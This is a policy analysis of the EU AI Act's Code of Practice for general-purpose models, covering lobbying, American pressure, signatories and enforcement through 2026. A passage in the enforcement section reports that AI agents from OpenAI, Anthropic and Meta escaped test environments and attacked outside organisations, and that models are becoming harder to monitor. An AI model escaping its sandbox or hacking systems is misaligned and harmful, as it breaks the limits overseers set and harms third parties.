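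On copyright, the draft asked for reasonable efforts to stop a model memorising works to the point of repeated infringement. The final Code requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against output that reproduces protected training content, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes. The draft exempted open-source developers from prohibiting infringing uses, but the final Code requires them to warn users about such uses in the documentation. According to Andrews, De Champris acknowledged that the safety measures were more streamlined but said the rules on opt-outs and copyright complaints had got worse.

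### Did American pressure weaken the Code?

The US government, companies, European lawmakers, civil society and the chairs all influenced the text or tried to. The best-known weakening of the text shows why it matters to distinguish between their influences. The first two drafts put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list. The third draft, on 11 March, moved it to the list for potential consideration, weeks before the US letter became public.

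On 25 March, eight negotiators of the AI Act protested to Virkkunen in a letter that Fortune published in full. Seven were current or former MEPs, including Brando Benifei, and the eighth was Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states' governments. They called narrowing the law through a code "dangerous, undemocratic". They argued that the drafters had confused two tests. The Act uses a model's capabilities or reach to decide whether the stricter rules apply, but once they do, the signatories argued, the provider must assess every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

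The Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), mentions fundamental rights, which supports the lawmakers, but it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which supports the drafters' filter. The final Code keeps the filter but requires companies to apply it to risks to fundamental rights.

Benifei already suspected that US pressure had influenced the draft. "I think there is pressure coming from the United States," he told Fortune, adding that it would be naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. He chaired the Parliament's delegation for relations with the US, so his suspicion was informed, but he offered no evidence that anyone had changed the draft for that reason.

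There is better evidence about the companies. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Both companies asked the drafters, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional risks, and the third draft made the change. The researchers took the shared wording as proof of coordination, though both companies could have copied it from a trade association. They found a similar pattern in copyright, where a duty of due diligence on other parties' datasets became "reasonable efforts" to obtain information.

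The investigation also described unequal access. Model providers had workshops with the chairs, and 15 of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations joined large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on them but could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, and Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said participants were then told that only minor changes were possible. The researchers also found that all three consultancies supporting the AI Office had business ties to model providers. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic.

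Regnier denied any "structural favouring", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. His denial is hard to reconcile with the workshops, which the chairs mention in the third draft. Google had told the Commission in January that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, and CCIA later made the same defence with its figure of 5%. Separate meetings with the companies that must carry out the rules are defensible, but they still give those companies an advantage. The investigation makes a strong case that companies had more access, but a weaker case that access caused particular changes, because the drafters may have had other reasons for making changes that companies requested. It dates from April, so it cannot explain what happened to the text afterwards.

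The chairs had their own reasons for making cuts. In their notes in the third draft, they attributed many changes to feedback about workload, duplication and unclear wording. They also wrote that they expected to "further streamline these processes" in the next draft, referring to the adequacy assessments in Commitment II.9. The early assessment of each model, to which Microsoft objected, then disappeared. The chairs had announced their plan to streamline the assessments in March, so this removal was not necessarily a concession to the American letter.

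Pressure for a stricter Code also had effects. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, replied to the lawmakers' letter that the drafters looked forward to engaging further. The five types of risk in the final text come directly from the definition the lawmakers had cited. In March, rightsholders complained that the copyright section "sets the bar so low" that it gave them no meaningful help (Fortune, 2025), and Spain and other governments wanted a comprehensive revision. The heavier duty on infringing output fits these demands better than Washington's.

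Little in the text can therefore be attributed to the US government alone, because its requests overlapped so closely with those of the companies that the same edit would have satisfied both. There is better evidence that it influenced the timetable. Besides Bertuzzi's report on the missed deadline, Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, attributed the delay partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. But the duties took effect without the general pause that the US government preferred.

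Nemitz and Oueslati accused a small number of US companies of pressing the Commission to put their interests ahead of the views of 1,000 stakeholders. After publication, five MEPs, including Benifei and McNamara, complained that the Code had lost provisions on public transparency at the last minute and had weaker ones on assessing and mitigating risk. They asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the final draft when most providers had "reportedly" received the full text, according to Andrews. If that is right, those providers had a chance to influence the last changes and Parliament did not.

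Benifei said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that providers had also "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. CCIA still found the Code too prescriptive and beyond the scope of the Act. The US Mission had raised similar objections to the draft in April.

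## Who signed the Code, and how the dispute continued

### The signatories

Most of the large American developers signed the final Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, were not on it. According to Kroet (2025), the first list, on 1 August 2025, had 26 names. The Commission's page gives no reason for the drop. The signatories have since set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently.

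xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The choice is a little surprising, because that chapter contains external evaluation, which American companies had disputed.

On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign any of the Code and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to the law-firm article *AI Act* on Mondaq. He complained of "over-reach" that would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". The US Mission had made a similar objection in April, when it said that parts of the draft were not found in the AI Act.

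Google signed with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it welcomed the final version as an improvement on the early drafts but listed three remaining worries: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The worries about copyright and trade secrets match requests in the US commentary. The worry about approvals is less clear, since the AI Office does not approve models before release, although a company can still lose time preparing the evaluations and the Model Report.

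### Did the EU force companies to sign?

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, thought the EU had pressured American companies into signing the Code. He spoke at the think tank CSIS on 30 July 2025, three days before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI took effect, and CSIS published the transcript as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He called the EU's approach "particularly disappointing" and said that the Europeans had American companies "over the barrel of a gun". In his account, a company that did not sign would face something "much more stringent" that the EU had not really defined, namely the AI Act itself. He suggested that companies gave in because they wanted access to a large market.

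This misdescribes how the Code relates to the AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a comment from the London foreign affairs institute Chatham House, makes the same point.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign the Code should still explain how its own measures meet the law, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. It may also face extra requests from the AI Office, because the Office will know less about how the company works.

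The European Commission also promised signatories leniency. It said that in the first year, the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would not reproach it for violating the Act. This offered less protection than it sounds, because the promise expired in August 2026, on the same day that the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

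Kratsios's objection to vagueness was better founded. The Act's lack of detail does put pressure on companies to sign the Code, but the Code supplies that detail. Google, xAI and Meta each made a different choice about signing, so "over the barrel of a gun" overstates the pressure.

Kratsios also objected to the design of the Act. He said that Europeans treat AI regulation as one set of rules across all sectors, whereas the US prefers rules by sector and use. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, should regulate AI in medical diagnostics, and the Department of Transportation should regulate it in vehicles, because they already know those fields. This is a good argument about AI products with one purpose, but it is less useful for general-purpose models, which have no single sector and whose most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, arise before anyone has built a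 product. Kratsios seemed to accept this in the same conversation, when he said that the federal government had a responsibility to evaluate models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and had the experts to do it. He added that such evaluation must not become "the dominant driving force" of AI policy.

### American pressure and the changes of 2026

The dispute also touched on trade. Chatham House noted that after the EU and the US reached a trade deal in the summer of 2025, the US Commerce Secretary did not rule out further talks on the EU's "attack on our tech companies". The phrase covers EU technology rules in general, so it is weak evidence that Washington made the AI Act itself a subject of negotiation.

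In 2026 the administration kept up its criticism of heavy regulation. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Later that year the US hosted a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina, where it urged other countries to avoid Europe's approach, according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. When Kratsios asked executives there what foreign governments should and should not do, Musk answered that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal" and that this slows technology down. His claim is wrong about general-purpose models, which need no permission in the EU.

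The EU did delay some of the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover AI in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but at least some now apply later. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which certain users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to enforce them, began on schedule. The Commission's first requests to companies concerned the same subjects as before: security, risk, copyright and training data. Washington had wanted the whole Act paused, so it got part of what it asked for, but no delay for the models covered by the Code.

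An American case against the Act appeared in September 2026. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that US companies bear a disproportionate share of the costs because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. The figures support the second half of that sentence:

- of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European;
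- American chatbots account for more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones for 0.03%;
- more than 76% of German companies that use AI rely on American models.

These numbers measure who is exposed to the rules, not what compliance costs. Because American companies dominate the market, even a rule that treated every company identically would fall mainly on them. Nagrath has a stronger point about fines. The EU calculates them from a company's worldwide turnover rather than its AI revenue, so a diversified company can face a large fine over a small part of its business. Microsoft's turnover in its 2025 financial year, for example, was $281.7 billion, while its projected annual revenue from AI was $13 billion, less than 5% of that.

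The 7% ceiling on fines that Nagrath cites applies to other parts of the Act. The ceiling for general-purpose models is 3%, which for Microsoft would be about $8.5 billion instead of almost $20 billion. That is still a large sum, but it is less than the $13 billion of AI revenue, some of which comes from infrastructure that the Act does not regulate. Nagrath also argues that Chinese companies can spend on innovation what their American rivals spend on compliance. This is plausible only if compliance costs are large compared with the companies' research budgets, which market shares cannot show.

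Chatham House made the opposite case in August 2025. It argued that the Code clarified the obligations in the world's most comprehensive AI law and gave other governments a "playbook" for making decisions about AI democratically. It also expected parts of the Code to influence rules elsewhere, though it noted that people dispute how far this happens with AI. The first claim is easier to defend. Chatham House's praise for a "transparent, inclusive process" fits poorly with the separate workshops for model providers that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had described in April. Chatham House did, however, want a public report on the drafting, including on how regulators should handle lobbying.

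### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers under the Act in the last week of August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received formal requests for information, but did not name them. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, what they did with outside safety recommendations, how they monitored a model's use after release, and how much access they gave to external evaluators. Companies had called external evaluation an addition to the Act.

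The Commission sent a second set of requests, about copyright, to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions. Companies must answer a formal request. If a company does not, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate a model itself or ask for specific changes.

By then the Commission had more urgent concerns. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.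 KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), which quotes Regnier via the news agency AFP, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Uuk, citing the outlet Rapporteur, reports that a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

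On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore describes the case as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both companies have signed the Code, which commits them to assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. That may make it harder for them to argue that such events are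 outside the AI Office's remit, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

These events also bear on Kratsios's claim. Signing did not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from scrutiny, and the reports of possible investigations name them, not Meta. In August, Meta disclosed an incident of its own, in which its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked that month whether the Commission had sent it questions. The EU may be supervising Meta more closely in private, but nothing in these reports suggests that it singled Meta out for refusing to sign.

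Some campaigners think enforcement still relies too much on trusting companies. The Future Society and two other groups, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results.

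### Washington's own turn to reviews and audits

While it criticised the EU, the US government began to review advanced models itself. In June 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and it worked with the company on security before they became available again, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The executive order of 2 June directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

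The administration showed the framework to companies on 4 August and said it would not publish it. Public knowledge of its contents comes from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but that nobody has clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It appears to leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, although these include the Chinese models that most worry Washington. A source quoted in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* said OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted rules for both closed and open-weight models.

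On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or founders of several AI companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the signatories. The companies also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, accepted outside auditing under the accord, though the accord's terms are much vaguer than the Code's.

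| | EU Code | US pre-release review | US accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Final text and drafts public | Unpublished | Trump posted the text online |
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet binding duties; fines for breaching the duties | Voluntary; the June order rules out mandatory licensing | Voluntary; "morally binding", in Trump's words |
| Models covered | All general-purpose models, with more duties for systemic risk | Reportedly only closed, highly capable models | Not defined in the press accounts |
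| Who checks | The company, independent evaluators and the AI Office | Government officials | The company, an external auditor and a board committee |

The arrangements share the idea that someone other than the developer should examine the most advanced models, an idea the US Mission had probably opposed in the draft Code. The American review goes further in one respect, because US officials get the model itself before it goes on the market, whereas under the Code the AI Office normally receives a report by the time of release. Reports suggest that the developer may have to limit its own employees' access during the period before release.

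The largest difference is in legal force. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts an American pledge that has no legal backing with the fines the same companies face in the EU. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", but on the day he signed it, Trump also promised not to support guardrails on AI.

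The word "voluntary" is nevertheless ambiguous in Washington as well as in Brussels. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Axios that the administration had reviewed its Astra model under the voluntary process, and added: "But we of course did it." After the export controls of June, few developers would want to risk declining. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime", much the same charge that Kratsios had made against the Code. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. Companies and the public can read the Code and check objections against its text, but only those briefed on the American framework can do the same with it.

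Kratsios's remarks in July 2025 suggest how he might reconcile the two positions. He saw testing models for weapons risks as work for federal experts, and a review led by security officials fits that view better than a general AI law does. The new review fits less well with his complaint in the same talk that the Biden administration had set "very weird, arbitrary limits" on testing before release. It also fits less well with his preference for rules by sector, because it depends on a model's abilities rather than its use.

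Virkkunen thinks the contrast is overdrawn. "I don't see that this is so like black and white," she told Axios at the G20 summit, arguing that Americans often reach similar safeguards through state laws and court cases. She is not a neutral judge, but the EU is also moving towards the American model in one respect. It is working on a framework for testing models before release and giving trusted partners early access, and is discussing this with the G7. The Financial Times reported that after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Brussels renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, which it had so far failed to persuade Trump to support.
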